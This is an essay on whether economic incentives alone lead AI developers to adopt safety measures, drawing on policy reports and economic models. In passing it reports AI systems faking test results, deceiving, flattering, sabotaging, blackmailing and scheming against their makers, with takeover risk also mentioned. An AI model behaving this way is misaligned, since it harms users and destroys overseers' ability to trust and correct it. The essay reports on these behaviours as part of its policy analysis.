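# Can economic incentives alone make AI developers adopt safety infrastructure?

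## The claim and the concepts it depends on

A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, build the most capable general-purpose AI systems. These systems write software, answer expert questions and carry out long tasks with little supervision. They can also cause harm when people misuse them for fraud and cyberattacks, when they malfunction, or when they act in ways nobody asked for. Developers can lower these risks by testing models, adding safeguards and monitoring them after release, but all of this takes money and time. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes most risk management in the industry as voluntary, with a few jurisdictions starting to write parts of it into law.

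A good deal therefore depends on whether developers will pay for safety because it suits them. Some people in AI policy think they will. Their argument runs:

1. AI developers maximise profit.
2. Safety infrastructure raises profit.
3. Developers will therefore adopt safety infrastructure, whatever their ethics.

The attraction is that nobody has to trust anybody's good intentions. Robert Armstrong, a Financial Times columnist, put the premise about profit bluntly in *AI companies are just companies*, on FT中文网, in April 2026: companies seek the highest return for shareholders up to the limits of the law, and when their principles conflict with that, "profit will win every time". Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, adopt the same premise without believing it. Their reason is that other motives will mostly push a company towards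 more care, so a company that cares only about money is a worst case. If even that company would be safe, a conscientious one should be too. (There is an exception. A founder who thinks a rival would handle the technology worse has an unselfish reason to hurry.)

Most of the dispute concerns the premise that safety raises profit. This premise is vague because the return on safety work depends on how much a company has already done. A first round of testing may pay for itself many times over, while a tenth may not. Safety work also has to do more than break even. Askell and colleagues point out that a company has no reason to spend on responsible development if the same money would earn more elsewhere, such as on a faster product.

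The claim has a weak version and a strong one. The weak version, that incentives produce some safety, is hard to deny. The strong version is that they produce enough safety without any law that binds every developer. "Enough" means that developers adopt every measure whose benefit to all the people it affects exceeds its cost. Advocates often argue for something closer to the weak version. Geoff Ralston, whose Safe AI Fund invests in startups that sell safety tools, wants to "make safety profitable", but concedes in *How profits can drive AI safety* that the gravest dangers are "unlikely to yield to purely profit-driven solutions". The LessWrong forum post *why ai safety should be for profit* lists lawsuits, regulatory fines, the need to keep talented staff and nervous investors as pressures on companies. The first two depend on law, and the post also includes a call for AI policy that adds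 to the pressure.

Ordinary liability law lets victims sue after the harm. A developer that fears a verdict has a financial reason to be careful, so the strong version can count liability as an economic incentive, even though that incentive comes from law rather than the market. The strong version does not rely on a *common rule*, which is a limit or duty, such as compulsory testing before release, that binds every competing developer at once.

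### What counts as safety infrastructure

Safety infrastructure means the tests, monitoring, containment, security, incident reporting, outside audits and staff that keep an AI system from causing harm. Bengio and colleagues catalogue dozens of practices, including red-teaming, in which a group plays the attacker to find weaknesses, and bug bounties, which pay outsiders to report flaws. Some developers vet their users or release a model to a small group first. In 2025, twelve companies published or updated a *frontier safety policy*, a document that sets out which model capabilities will trigger which safeguards. Evidence on how well these practices work remains limited, so a developer that adopts all of them can't be sure how much protection they provide.

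Who benefits differs a great deal from one measure to the next, and the profit argument fares differently in each case.

*Customer-facing safety* brings a benefit that the buyer notices. *ceselder's shortform*, a LessWrong thread, mentions a product that does not leak a user's personal details and a coding tool that does not fake its test results. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, makes a broader commercial case. He told Fortune that enterprises want models they can easily control and understand, according to Semafor's *Anthropic reportedly preparing for IPO* (2025), though he had a commercial interest in saying so because Anthropic sells such models. The LessWrong thread also includes the objection that research into a model's inner workings, or into stopping a model from scheming against its makers, probably does not make the product more profitable.

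*Firm-protecting safety* mainly spares the developer a loss. Customers may never learn how well a company guards its model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, but a thief who copies them takes something that cost hundreds of millions of dollars to make. Anthropic described other possible losses in the papers it filed on 26 October 2026 to sell shares to the public. The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* quotes a passage saying that dangerous capabilities discovered only after release may force the company to "withdraw, retrain, or modify deployed models at significant expense". Such passages show that a loss is conceivable, but they don't show that it would be large. Jay Ritter, who studies share offerings, notes in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* that companies going public commonly disclose a wide range of risks.

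*Public-protecting safety* mostly benefits outsiders. A developer that holds back a model because it might help someone make a pathogen protects millions of people who will never pay it anything. Developers do accept some costs to protect outsiders. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. But the companies still released the models, and adding a safeguard to a product usually costs less than withholding it.

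The classes overlap. Securing model weights protects the developer and also anyone a thief might use them to attack. Law can also move a measure from one class to another. Once courts make a developer pay for harm to strangers, measures that protect strangers also reduce the developer's liability.

### Harm to outsiders and what buyers cannot see

The strong version would be true in an ideal market. Askell and colleagues accept that if markets function well, and companies and buyers both know exactly how much harm to expect from a product, companies should invest as much in safety as society would want. Buyers would pay less for a dangerous product or not buy it at all.

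Buyers of AI cannot judge its safety well. Askell and colleagues compare them to people trying to evaluate aviation software, which hardly anyone outside the industry can inspect. Buyers could wait to see which products cause accidents, but that is a poor substitute for inspection when an early accident might do irreversible harm.

Even a perfectly informed buyer would ignore part of the harm, because part of it is an *externality*, a cost or benefit that falls on people who are not party to the decision. In 2018 Volkswagen recalled more than 8,000 cars over a possible brake fault. Brake failures would have harmed pedestrians and other drivers as well as the owners. Bengio and colleagues give the example of AI systems that produce sexual images of real people without their consent, whose victims suffer harm that appears in nobody's accounts.

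Developers also impose externalities on one another. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) raises the prospect that one company's disaster could devastate the whole sector, which it calls an "AI Three Mile Island" after the 1979 accident at an American nuclear plant. Anthropic gives its investors a similar warning, quoted in Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*, that a serious incident involving any frontier AI could bring public backlash and sweeping regulation. Every developer therefore has a strong reason to want its rivals to be careful, but a weaker reason to be careful itself because, as Grey and Segerie (2025) observe in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, each company benefits from the others' spending on safety and would rather not share the cost.

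### The price of safety and the value of speed

The *alignment tax* is the money, time or performance a developer gives up by adopting a safety measure. Jan Leike, then an alignment researcher at OpenAI, treated these three losses separately in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*. He proposed measuring lost performance by the extra computing needed to make up for it. If a safer model has to write two answers and keep the better one to match a less safe model, the tax is 100 per cent. He thought even a 10 per cent performance tax might be prohibitive in a competitive market with no universal standard, because business customers can switch models easily.

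Leike's example was InstructGPT, a version of OpenAI's early model GPT-3 with extra training in following instructions. He guessed that its development cost 5 to 20 per cent of what GPT-3 had cost, and the first run through the process took about nine months. Most customers preferred InstructGPT to untuned models of similar size, so the alignment tax on usefulness was negative (some writers call this an *alignment windfall*). Leike added that the preference figures left out content restrictions, which can make a model refuse legitimate work. His figures date from the GPT-3 period and do not carry over to today's models.

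Delay hurts most where there is a *first-mover advantage*, the extra profit or market share that goes to whoever deploys first. Customers dislike switching, and an early lead helps a company secure scarce chips, data and researchers. Askell and colleagues admit that AI may not work this way. Later entrants can copy the leader's research and learn from its mistakes, and some scholars argue that followers often do better. If that holds for AI, companies gain little by rushing to deploy, and the case against the strong version is much weaker.

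Competition can produce a *race to the bottom*. One developer trims its testing to gain a few weeks. Its rivals then expect a worse position in the market, so they trim theirs too. All of them end up roughly where they began, but with riskier products than they would have chosen jointly. *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a commentary on the share filing, interprets Anthropic as already reasoning partly along these lines, since it will admit outside evaluators on its own but will slow down only if the whole industry does. Competition can also produce a *race to the top*, in which one developer's safety practice pushes rivals to match it, perhaps because large customers have begun to ask for it.

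### Market failure in the International AI Safety Report

Bengio and colleagues classify most of these problems as market failures. More than 100 experts contributed to their report, the second in a series that began with the 2023 summit of governments at Bletchley Park. They conclude that companies have less reason to invest in safety when harm is diffuse, delayed or hard to trace, and that a company that delays a release for further testing risks losing customers to a less cautious one. Governments may face a similar choice when they see AI as a strategic asset and doubt that other countries will hold back.

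Legal liability may not fill the gap left by other economic incentives. Responsibility for a harm may lie with the company that made the model, the one that built an application on it, the one that deployed the application, or the user. Victims also see little of how a developer managed its risks, which makes it hard to trace an injury to a particular design choice.

This is a cautious synthesis of other people's research. It does not measure how much safety work competition has displaced, and it reports that several leading developers have voluntarily adopted common safety measures, though there is little evidence on their long-term effect. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) makes a similar point about theory: competition does not always reduce safety, because liability, coordination and the value of a reliable product can change the outcome. Anyone who claims that competition has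 an effect on safety therefore has to show it in the specific setting they are discussing.

### An invented example

In an invented example, a safety measure costs a developer $100m and cuts the chance of a $50bn accident by one percentage point. This reduces society's expected loss by $500m (1% of $50bn), five times what the measure costs.

A safety measure might cost a developer $100m and prevent $500m of harm. If the developer would bear only 10 per cent of that harm, through lawsuits, repairs and lost business, it gains only $50m from the measure and declines to adopt it. If customers will pay $60m more in total for the safer product, the gain rises to $110m and the developer adopts the measure. But if the measure also delays the launch and $200m of sales go to a rival, the developer declines again.

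| Situation | Developer's gain | Developer's cost | Net | Decision | Share of harm needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer bears 10% of the harm | $50m | $100m | −$50m | Declines | 20% |
| Customers also pay $60m more | $110m | $100m | +$10m | Adopts | 8% |
| Delay also loses $200m of sales | $110m | $300m | −$190m | Declines | 48% |

In general, the developer adopts a measure when

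*s* × *p* × *H* + *R* > *C* + *L*

Here *s* is the share of the harm that the developer bears, *p* the reduction in the chance of an accident, *H* the size of the harm, *R* the extra revenue from customers, *C* the direct cost and *L* the sales lost through delay. The last column of the table gives the value of *s* at which the two sides are equal.

Most of the developer's $200m loss is not a loss to society, because the rival collects the money. A rule that delayed both companies equally would remove this loss and return the developer to a gain of $10m.

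For customer-facing safety, *R* can be large, and for firm-protecting safety, *s* is close to 100 per cent. The strong version of the claim is weakest for public-protecting safety, which tends to have a low *s* and an *R* near zero, and which raises *L* when it causes delay. Developers also have to guess at *p*, because computer scientists cannot yet give firm numerical assurances that a system will avoid a particular harm. An overconfident developer may therefore reject a measure that is in its own interest.

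### What the different kinds of evidence can show

- Arguments from self-interest identify ways in which safety could pay. They leave open how often it does, and how much.
- Economic models of markets work out the conditions under which a profit-seeking company invests enough. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, for example, finds that competing firms which build products on a language model generally spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's profit, while the model's supplier may spend too little.
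- Models of races, and of restraint by one developer or by all, trace what happens when speed is valuable. Their results apply to real companies only as far as their assumptions do.
- A behavioural experiment shows what people choose when a simulated race rewards haste. Its participants are not company boards with investors to answer to.
- Purchasing terms, insurance policies and court cases give real values for *R* and *s*, at least for the kinds of harm that have already happened.
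- Other industries show how safety spread over decades. Askell and colleagues credit regulation, self-regulation, liability and market forces jointly, which makes it hard to tell what the market would have done by itself.
- The record of company commitments shows whether a promise survives once keeping it becomes expensive.
- The incidents and pauses of 2026 come closest to a direct test. There are few of them, and a company that halts training after an accident may be moved by conscience, fear of regulators and worry about its valuation all at once.

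## The case that self-interest is enough

### Safety work that pays at once

Developers already do some safety work because it makes their products better. The usual example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare a model's answers and the developer trains the model to give the kind they prefer. Researchers valued the method as a way to make models less toxic and dangerous. Nearly every leading developer now uses it, or a variant in which another AI does the comparing, because a model trained this way is much better at conversation and following instructions. Nathan Labenz, who tested an early GPT-4 that OpenAI had trained only to be helpful, found it "totally amoral". It proposed targeted assassination as a way to slow AI progress. OpenAI could hardly have sold that model to businesses, so it had a commercial reason to train the behaviour out.

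Alignment is the problem of getting an AI system to do what people intend, and RLHF is an alignment windfall because it helps with that problem and also makes money. People who use the term usually count only gains that arrive within 3 to 12 months. A measure that pays for itself after three years is still an alignment tax, and a startup that plans a few months ahead will treat it as one. Companies can also adopt only the windfalls they know about, and a company that finds one may keep it secret, so advocates want researchers to look for windfalls and publish them. Elicit, a company that makes an AI research assistant, offers itself as an example. Its software splits a research task into small steps that a person can check, which makes the system easier to supervise. Customers also pay for this feature because their reputations depend on the results.

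Rinehart (2026), in *AI Has Been A Race to the Bottom, Towards Alignment*, goes further, arguing that the pressure to release new models has itself produced better alignment tools. His main evidence comes from Petri, an automated auditor that tries to draw out deception, sabotage or flattery from a model in long, realistic conversations, which a second model scores. Scores for misaligned behaviour fell sharply during 2025 even though the models became more capable. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all improved, but xAI, Rinehart admits, is "a different story altogether". xAI competes in the same market, so if competition were enough to produce alignment, it should have worked on xAI too. Rinehart also accepts that the trend may not hold for much more capable models.

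A comparison with clean energy supports the hope that today's taxes will become tomorrow's windfalls. Solar panels cost about $100 per watt in the 1970s and now cost less than $0.30. In 2015 Georgetown, a conservative city in Texas, switched to renewable electricity because wind and solar offered lower and steadier long-term costs. Alignment might follow the same path, with early spending that looks like charity and later adoption that needs no idealism. But the people who draw this comparison credit the fall in price to deliberate research, policy support and growing scale, and they ask governments to fund neglected alignment research in the same way. So the comparison supports a weaker claim than the strong version. Once a safety measure is cheap, the market will spread it, but governments may have to help make it cheap. (A subsidy has its own difficulty, which is that companies could relabel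 ordinary product research as safety research to collect it.)

The main objection to relying on windfalls is that buyers reward only the behaviour they can see. RLHF works as long as people can tell a good answer from a bad one. But nobody can reliably judge 100,000 lines of code too complicated to follow, so a model could satisfy its raters and still contain a serious flaw. People who present alignment as a competitive advantage concede that current methods are very unlikely to be enough for systems far more capable than humans. Windfalls therefore cover customer-facing safety well, but any protection they give the public is a matter of luck. A developer may also respond to a better safety technique by moving faster until its risk is back where it started. However, developers have so many other reasons to hurry that a new technique may not change their pace much.

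### Unsafe systems that nobody will accept

Soon after OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, some people who wanted the United States to build advanced AI before China began to argue that solving alignment was the way to win. They reasoned that society would not let a company deploy a system that people believed had a 10 per cent chance of destroying humanity, so a developer could build the most capable system in the world and be unable to sell it. Unsolved alignment would then limit revenue as a chip shortage does, and a profit-seeking company would spend heavily to solve it. Even if the company saw only a 50 per cent chance that public alarm would block deployment, a solution would be worth a great deal.

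The argument relies on the prediction that people will take AI safety seriously once AI systems do something frightening. Advocates expect the press, employees, boards and security agencies to then put pressure on developers. They expect a shift like the one in early 2020, when most Americans paid little attention to covid in February and much of the country was in lockdown a few weeks later. They admit that the response will probably be clumsy, but they think this helps their case, because a frightened public is unlikely to accept "probably not" when it asks whether a system will go wrong.

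Most of this pressure would work through governments, which could pass laws banning deployment or requiring licenses like those for new medicines. If politicians impose either on every developer, the strong version no longer applies, because developers would be responding to a common rule. Boards, employees and customers could apply some pressure without a law, but they would need to understand the danger and agree on what to demand.

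Developers would also have a reason to solve only the problems that block a sale. Buck Shlegeris describes how this could happen in Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model*. A developer that shares the concerns of the people who want safety will choose the measures that remove the most risk for their cost, but one that acts under pressure from others will choose whatever satisfies them at the lowest cost. Employees with loosely held opinions might settle for a visible gesture. Outside risk assessors have to focus on what they can justify to their audience, so the company will focus on that too. Shlegeris says a legal ceiling on the yearly risk of an AI takeover would in theory push companies towards efficient choices, but he thinks such a ceiling is implausible and expects that any official risk assessment would be inaccurate.

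Economic incentives could still lead companies to do some safety work that protects the public, at least from dangers that frighten people. As deployment depends more on evidence of safety, safety teams become more useful to product teams, and companies have less reason to treat the two as rivals for money. These incentives would do less about dangers that arise before deployment, such as a model that misbehaves while its developer is still training it or using it internally.

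### Safety as a product

Companies can also profit by selling safety to the developers and to the businesses that use their models. A startup can monitor an AI system for misuse, test it for weaknesses or filter its outputs. Supporters compare this to a card payment, which passes through a shop terminal, a payment processor, a card network and at least one bank. Each can catch fraud, so leaving the whole job to the bank would be odd. A request to an AI system may likewise pass through several companies' software before it has any effect.

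Supporters also think that companies would do this work better than charities. Venture investors put roughly $190bn into AI in 2025. One startup, Flapping Airplanes, raised $180m in a single round, about as much as some of the largest funders of AI safety give in a year. Charitable funding can also disappear suddenly, as it did when the FTX Future Fund collapsed in 2022 after giving about $32m to AI safety projects in six months. And a company finds out quickly whether anyone wants what it makes, so it is less likely than a research group to spend years on a problem that interests only its funder.

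Law creates much of the demand in this plan. Supporters rely partly on lawsuits and fines to make companies spend, and their examples also involve legal pressure. xAI, for instance, added technical limits to its chatbot Grok after California's attorney general opened an investigation into sexualised images of real people. The plan also relies on government policy to make safety a business necessity rather than just an ethical concern, as costly breaches helped to do for cybersecurity. The separate case for safety startups begins with the concession that markets price safety badly and that, without regulation, companies cut corners at other people's expense. One of its better points is that governments can more easily require a safeguard once companies can buy it. That is a good reason to found such startups, but it means they would make regulation easier rather than replace it.

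Critics worry that a safety startup will drift from its mission. Customers usually buy things that improve their own lives now, so a company that follows its revenue may move towards work that does little for anyone else, and its founders can justify every step. The critics' favourite example is OpenAI, which began in 2015 as a non-profit with a commitment to safety, created a for-profit subsidiary in 2019, and by 2024 had dropped the word "safely" from the mission statement in its tax filing. Defenders of startups answer that non-profits also drift, towards whatever grantmakers and academic conferences reward, and that a company's failure is at least visible to everyone.

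This is a fair defence of safety startups, but it doesn't show that economic incentives alone are enough. Startups can find buyers for safety products that serve a developer's customers or protect the developer itself, but they will have much more trouble selling products that could give it a reason to delay a profitable model.

### Self-preservation

An AI catastrophe that killed everyone would kill the developer's shareholders and end its profits, so the developer has a selfish reason to prevent one. This argument is unusual because it applies directly to safety measures that protect the public. It holds without pressure from customers or courts, as long as executives want to live and believe the danger is real.

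AI Impacts' *Incentives to create AI systems known to pose extinction risks* (2022) replies that a person can care a great deal about human survival and still take the risk. In one example, a person must decide whether to deploy the largest model yet or try to stop the project. He believes models will become a threat to humanity at some size, but thinks there is only a 1 per cent chance that this one is dangerous. He values humanity's future a lot, but less than ten times as much as his career, so to him a 1 per cent chance of losing it is equivalent to losing less than a tenth of his career. Stopping the project would set his career back by more than that, so he deploys the model.

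The case for a delay is much stronger when other people's lives are counted. Suppose that a delay would lower the chance of extinction by one in a thousand, and that an executive values her own life at $100m. The delay is worth $100,000 to her. If it would also reduce the value of her shares by $10m, she has no selfish reason to agree to it. At only $1m per life, the same delay is worth $8tn to the world's eight billion people. An executive who risks her own life bears only a tiny share of the harm.

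Competition makes this worse. AI Impacts notes that if people expect others to deploy dangerous systems anyway, even those who would otherwise have refused have a reason to go ahead. Katja Grace of AI Impacts compares this to a city that drags in a giant wooden horse because other cities are doing so, without knowing whether it holds treasure or soldiers. A rival's recklessness would make a company's own caution pointless only if it made disaster nearly certain. If one company's system has a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe and a second company adds an independent 10 per cent, the total rises to 19 per cent.

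The problem would remain even if whoever took the risk bore all of the harm. Allan Dafoe, who studies the governance of AI, defines competitive pressure as how much a little more effort raises the chance of winning. A company far ahead or far behind gains little from extra effort. When rivals are level, a small sacrifice of safety may decide the contest, so a company may rationally accept more danger to itself to keep up.

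Self-preservation probably deters executives from a gamble that they think will kill them. It deters them much less when the risk is 1 per cent or decades away, or when they do not believe in it. It also provides no protection against harms they would survive, such as a wave of fraud or a cyberattack on a hospital.

### A shared reputation

AI companies may also protect one another because customers cannot easily tell which of them is safe. If ChatGPT fails to solve a client's problem, Anthropic can show that Claude solves it and win the client. If ChatGPT blackmails the client, Anthropic cannot easily show that Claude is safer, because such failures are rare and a demonstration in which Claude behaves well is weak evidence. The client may give up on AI altogether. A company therefore gains when its rivals are less capable but loses when they have a scandal, which gives it a reason to publish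 its safety research and keep its other research secret.

Some of what companies do fits this prediction. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, a conversation from early 2025, Anthropic published all of its work on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. But Amodei explained this by saying that such knowledge is a public good, so it is unclear from this example whether the company acted from self-interest or principle. Self-interest could also discourage publication, because a company whose alignment methods let it deploy when its rivals cannot would have a reason to keep those methods secret.

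Sharing safety research costs little once the research exists, but each company has an incentive to let the others pay for it. Suppose that a scandal would cost each of five companies $20m and that a $30m safety programme would prevent it. The programme would save them $100m in total, but a company that paid for it alone would spend $10m more than it saved, so none would start the work. Self-interested companies would therefore share safety research generously but produce too little of it.

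Customers can also detect some differences between models immediately, such as when one refuses a legitimate request that another accepts. A business that sees this will switch suppliers rather than abandon AI. The reputation argument therefore applies best to rare and frightening failures, where companies have a reason to adopt firm-protecting safety on behalf of the whole industry. This benefits outsiders only when the harm they might suffer would also be widely reported.

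### The race to the top

Anthropic bases its theory of its own purpose on competition. Its *Making AI systems you can rely on* lists "Ignite a race to the top on safety" among the company's values and describes a market in which developers "must compete to develop the most safe and secure AI systems". In Amodei's account, one company first has to show that it can be careful and still compete. Customers, regulators and job applicants then begin to expect the same care from everyone, and rivals copy the company because doing so has become profitable.

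Amodei gave the Council on Foreign Relations three pieces of evidence. Anthropic funded interpretability research for about four years while the research had no commercial value. It held back the first version of Claude for roughly six months, just before ChatGPT appeared, because it was unsure of the model's safety and did not want to start a race. It was also the first to publish a responsible scaling policy, its name for a frontier safety policy, and the other companies all did the same "within a few months".

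The interpretability research and the delay cost Anthropic money, by Amodei's account, so they are evidence that it acted from conscience rather than for profit. The delay also fits the theory poorly, because OpenAI released ChatGPT and the race began anyway, after Anthropic had given up a chance to lead it. Of these examples, rivals followed only the scaling policy.

Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, disputes how well even that worked. He has called the global race to build human-level AI a "very risky gamble" (Nolan, 2025, *Another OpenAI researcher quits*). In *Don't rely on a race to the top*, Adler (2025) accepts that competition fixes some problems quickly. When customers complain that a model is unreliable or untrustworthy, its developer may promise a fix the same day, and once one company finds a solution, its rivals have to find one too. But Meta published its safety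 framework 17 months after Anthropic's, which is hard to reconcile with Amodei's recollection that everyone followed within months. Adler argues that safety requires every relevant developer to adopt safe enough practices, while competition only encourages them to improve. He calls this the "adoption problem". He wants to pair the race to the top with regulation that "lifts up the floor", and acknowledges that, as far as he knows, Anthropic has never said the race would be sufficient.

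It is also unclear how much of the copying Anthropic caused. *Two Anthropics* (Dubach, 2026) notes that developers under the same regulatory pressure could have arrived at similar policies independently. But rivals also put pressure on Anthropic. Noam Brown of OpenAI, for example, has publicly said that Anthropic's tests of whether its models could do AI research were too weak. Such criticism takes little effort and may well make a company more careful.

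The theory works best for safety measures that protect customers, since customers reward them directly. Economic incentives can also spread measures that protect the public, but only if outsiders can observe them and other developers can copy them without too much cost. A published policy meets both conditions more easily than a six-month release delay.

### What investors allow

A company that leads a race to the top needs enough money to stay near the front, and its backers may not share its aims. Training a leading model takes so much computing power that only large technology companies and very large investors can pay for it. They are unlikely to spend billions on a developer that might decline to release the model out of concern for the public. On this view, even a developer founded to promote safety has to act like a profit-maximiser, because its backers can otherwise take their money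 to a rival. When OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, Microsoft came close to hiring much of the company's staff within days, and Altman returned to his post.

If this is right, it confirms that AI developers maximise profit but weakens the conclusion that they will be safe. Investors don't object to safety work that makes a product more reliable, because reliable products sell. They have more reason to object to a unilateral delay, or to a law that would make delay compulsory. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) describes developers calling for limits on the industry while Alex Bores, a New York assembly member, accuses OpenAI of trying to weaken or defeat bills for compulsory outside audits in Massachusetts and other states. OpenAI says it is working on safeguards that governments don't yet require, including a policy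 for publicly reporting serious incidents.

In 2026 Anthropic refused a demand from the US Secretary of War to remove safeguards from its models, although a $200m contract was at stake. The refusal may have pleased other customers and some of its staff, so it could have been good business as well as principled. Either way, investors evidently leave a developer's leaders some freedom to turn down revenue. But self-interest cannot guarantee that leaders will use that freedom, and those at another company may prefer to take the contract.

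### Uneven adoption

That difference between companies leads to an objection that applies even if safety research goes very well. Suppose researchers invent a test that makes AI much safer but slows down whoever uses it, and no law requires it. Only cautious developers adopt it. The reckless ones pull ahead, attract more investment and use their better models to speed up their own research, which extends their lead. The same thing happens with each new optional safeguard, so safety techniques could improve while a less careful company ends up in front.

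The argument's weakest step, as its proponents acknowledge, is the claim that caution slows a developer down. The top developers have had similar capabilities despite different attitudes to safety, and careful testing can reveal faults that would have been expensive to fix later. The objection also doesn't apply to some safety measures. A reckless developer will adopt an alignment windfall for the same reason as any other, and a company gains little advantage by leaving out a safeguard that costs almost nothing. The objection applies to expensive measures, especially public-protecting safety that causes delay.

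Anthropic warned of this danger in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), saying that a slowdown which "simply lets the least cautious actors catch up" could leave everyone less safe. One sceptical reader asked which actors Anthropic had in mind, since every developer can describe its rivals as less cautious and use them as a reason to continue. A company can give this reason sincerely and still be wrong about who is reckless. A rule that applied to every developer would remove much of the need to guess, because each could slow down knowing that its rivals had to do the same.

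## Models in which the market pays for safety

A travel agency that answers customers through an AI chatbot loses money when the chatbot gives bad advice, so it will pay more for a safer one. This gives the developer a reason to make one. Economists can write these incentives as equations and calculate how much each company would spend. The three models below are theoretical and were not fitted to the accounts of real AI companies.

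### A provider and its clients

Tsoy models one AI provider that supplies a language model to several competing client firms. The AI lowers the clients' operating costs but sometimes causes accidents, such as a chatbot that gives unqualified legal advice to someone who wants to cancel a booking. The client pays for the accident, either through a damaged reputation, which is a market incentive, or through a regulator's penalty, which comes from law. The provider pays nothing directly. The companies act in a fixed order:

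1. The provider decides how much safety training to do.
2. Each client bargains with the provider over the fee for access.
3. Each client decides how much further safety training to do with its own data.
4. The clients compete by choosing how much to sell.

Each company looks ahead, so the provider chooses its safety training knowing how the clients will respond. A client's cost per sale is

*c* = *a* + *b* / *n^β*

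Here *a* is the cost that would remain if training were perfect, *b* sets the size of the avoidable accident cost, *n* is the amount of safety data, and *β* is how quickly accidents fall as the data grows.

Suppose that *a* is $10 per booking, *b* is $20 and *β* is 0.5, so that *n^β* is the square root of *n*. The avoidable accident cost is then $2 per booking with 100 training examples, $1 with 400 and 50 cents with 1,600. An agency that sells 10,000 bookings and pays $10 per example would spend $3,000 to go from 100 examples to 400 and would save $10,000. Going from 400 to 1,600 would cost another $12,000 and save only $5,000. If the agency cared only about its own accident costs, it would stop at about 460 examples.

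The provider's safety data also helps, though less, because it isn't about the client's own business. If *β* stays at 0.5 and 10,000 of the provider's examples are worth 100 of the agency's, the agency needs only 360 of its own to reach 460. If the provider's contribution doubles in value to 200, the agency cuts its own to 260 and the chatbot is as safe as before. More work by the provider makes the product safer only once the provider's contribution exceeds the total the client wanted, which is 460 in this example.

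### Why clients invest more than the industry would like

Clients pay for more examples than the reduction in accidents alone would justify, because a client with lower costs can also sell more. Some of the extra sales come from its rivals, so they are a gain for the client but only a transfer within the industry. Tsoy therefore finds that competing clients invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's total profit.

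The size of this effect depends on the number of clients and on how similar their products are, measured from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). With five clients and a similarity of 0.5, the formulas imply that 57 cents of every dollar a client gains from lower accident costs comes out of its rivals' profits. The table applies the same formulas to three markets, with *β* at 0.5 and the provider's contribution held fixed. Market welfare means the companies' profits plus the benefit customers get from what they buy.

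| Market | Client's safety data against the level that maximises industry profit | Against the level that maximises market welfare |
|---|---|---|
| Two clients, similarity 0.5 | 21% more | 17% less |
| Five clients, similarity 0.5 | 76% more | 4% less |
| Five clients, similarity 0.8 | 138% more | 12% more |

So a client can invest more than is best for its industry and still invest too little for its customers. Competition pushes clients past the second benchmark as well only when they are numerous or sell very similar products. Market welfare also leaves out uncompensated harm to customers from accidents. Counting that harm does not always justify more safety, because safer products are cheaper to supply, so companies sell more of them, which adds to the accidents that training cannot prevent.

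More competition can lower safety spending, even though competing companies spend more on safety than the same companies would as a cartel. When the number of clients rises from two to five at a similarity of 0.5, each client's target for safety data falls by 22 per cent, because each has fewer sales over which to spread the cost.

### Why the provider may invest too little

The provider's safety training benefits every client, but the provider earns money from it only through fees. Suppose extra training would cost $300,000 and save each of five clients $100,000 of safety work. The industry would gain $200,000. But if bargaining gives the provider half of each client's saving, it would collect $250,000 and lose $50,000, so it won't do the extra training.

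The clients could solve this by paying $65,000 each, which would leave all six companies better off. They don't, because each client bargains separately, after the provider has already spent the money. The provider invests more when clients pay a flat subscription on top of running costs than when they pay a charge for each use. A charge for each use makes every sale more expensive, so clients use the AI less and have less to gain from it.

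The shortfall is not certain. With enough clients, the provider may do so much safety training that the clients stop doing any themselves. Competition among the clients then raises the fees they will pay for a safer product, which can push the provider's investment above the level that is best for the industry.

### Minimum standards, audits, fines and subsidies

A government could require every client's finished product to meet a minimum safety level. In Tsoy's model, this requirement has no effect if clients already meet it. A higher minimum makes the products safer and never leads the provider to do less safety work, but it lowers profits. If the minimum is too strict, clients may choose not to use the AI.

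A regulator could instead audit the provider and require a minimum amount of safety training. As long as the clients still add their own, a moderate requirement raises the industry's total profit, because the provider does work that is cheaper to do once than five times. But the clients cut their own safety training by the same amount, so the final products are no safer. The requirement improves safety only if it exceeds the level the clients would have reached without it.

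Fines work by raising *b*, the cost of avoidable accidents. When *β* is 0.5, doubling *b* leads a client to aim for 59 per cent more safety data. Subsidies make the data cheaper without reducing profits as fines do, but somebody has to fund them. They should go to the clients if the clients are still investing, and otherwise to the provider. These results all assume perfect enforcement, and an audit that misses unsafe models would achieve less.

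Making the provider liable for accidents may do little to improve safety. If a law moves part of the existing liability from clients to the provider, the provider raises its fees to cover it and safety stays the same. This assumes that the two sides bargain over the client's safety work as well as the fee. A law that increases total liability does raise safety spending when training can prevent the accidents. When training can't prevent them, the extra cost makes the whole business less profitable and may reduce safety spending.

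### When a weak rule backfires

In *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025) find that weak minimum standards can backfire. They model a generalist company that builds a general-purpose AI system and a specialist company that adapts it for a particular use. In their model, safer products bring in more revenue, and the two companies agree how to split that revenue before either invests.

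In the paper's numerical example, the companies split the revenue equally. Without regulation, the generalist brings the technology to a safety level of 0.25, the specialist adds another 0.25, and each earns 0.1875. Suppose a regulator then requires the specialist's product to reach 0.49, slightly below its current 0.50. The generalist can now do no safety work, knowing that the law will force the specialist to supply the full 0.49. If the split stays equal, the generalist's profit rises to 0.245, the specialist's falls almost to zero, and the product ends up slightly less safe than it was without the rule. With a minimum just above 0.375, safety would fall by a quarter.

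(In the paper's own calculation the companies renegotiate the split after the regulator announces the rule. The generalist then does some safety work but takes about 88 per cent of the revenue, and the specialist only breaks even. Safety still falls to 0.49.)

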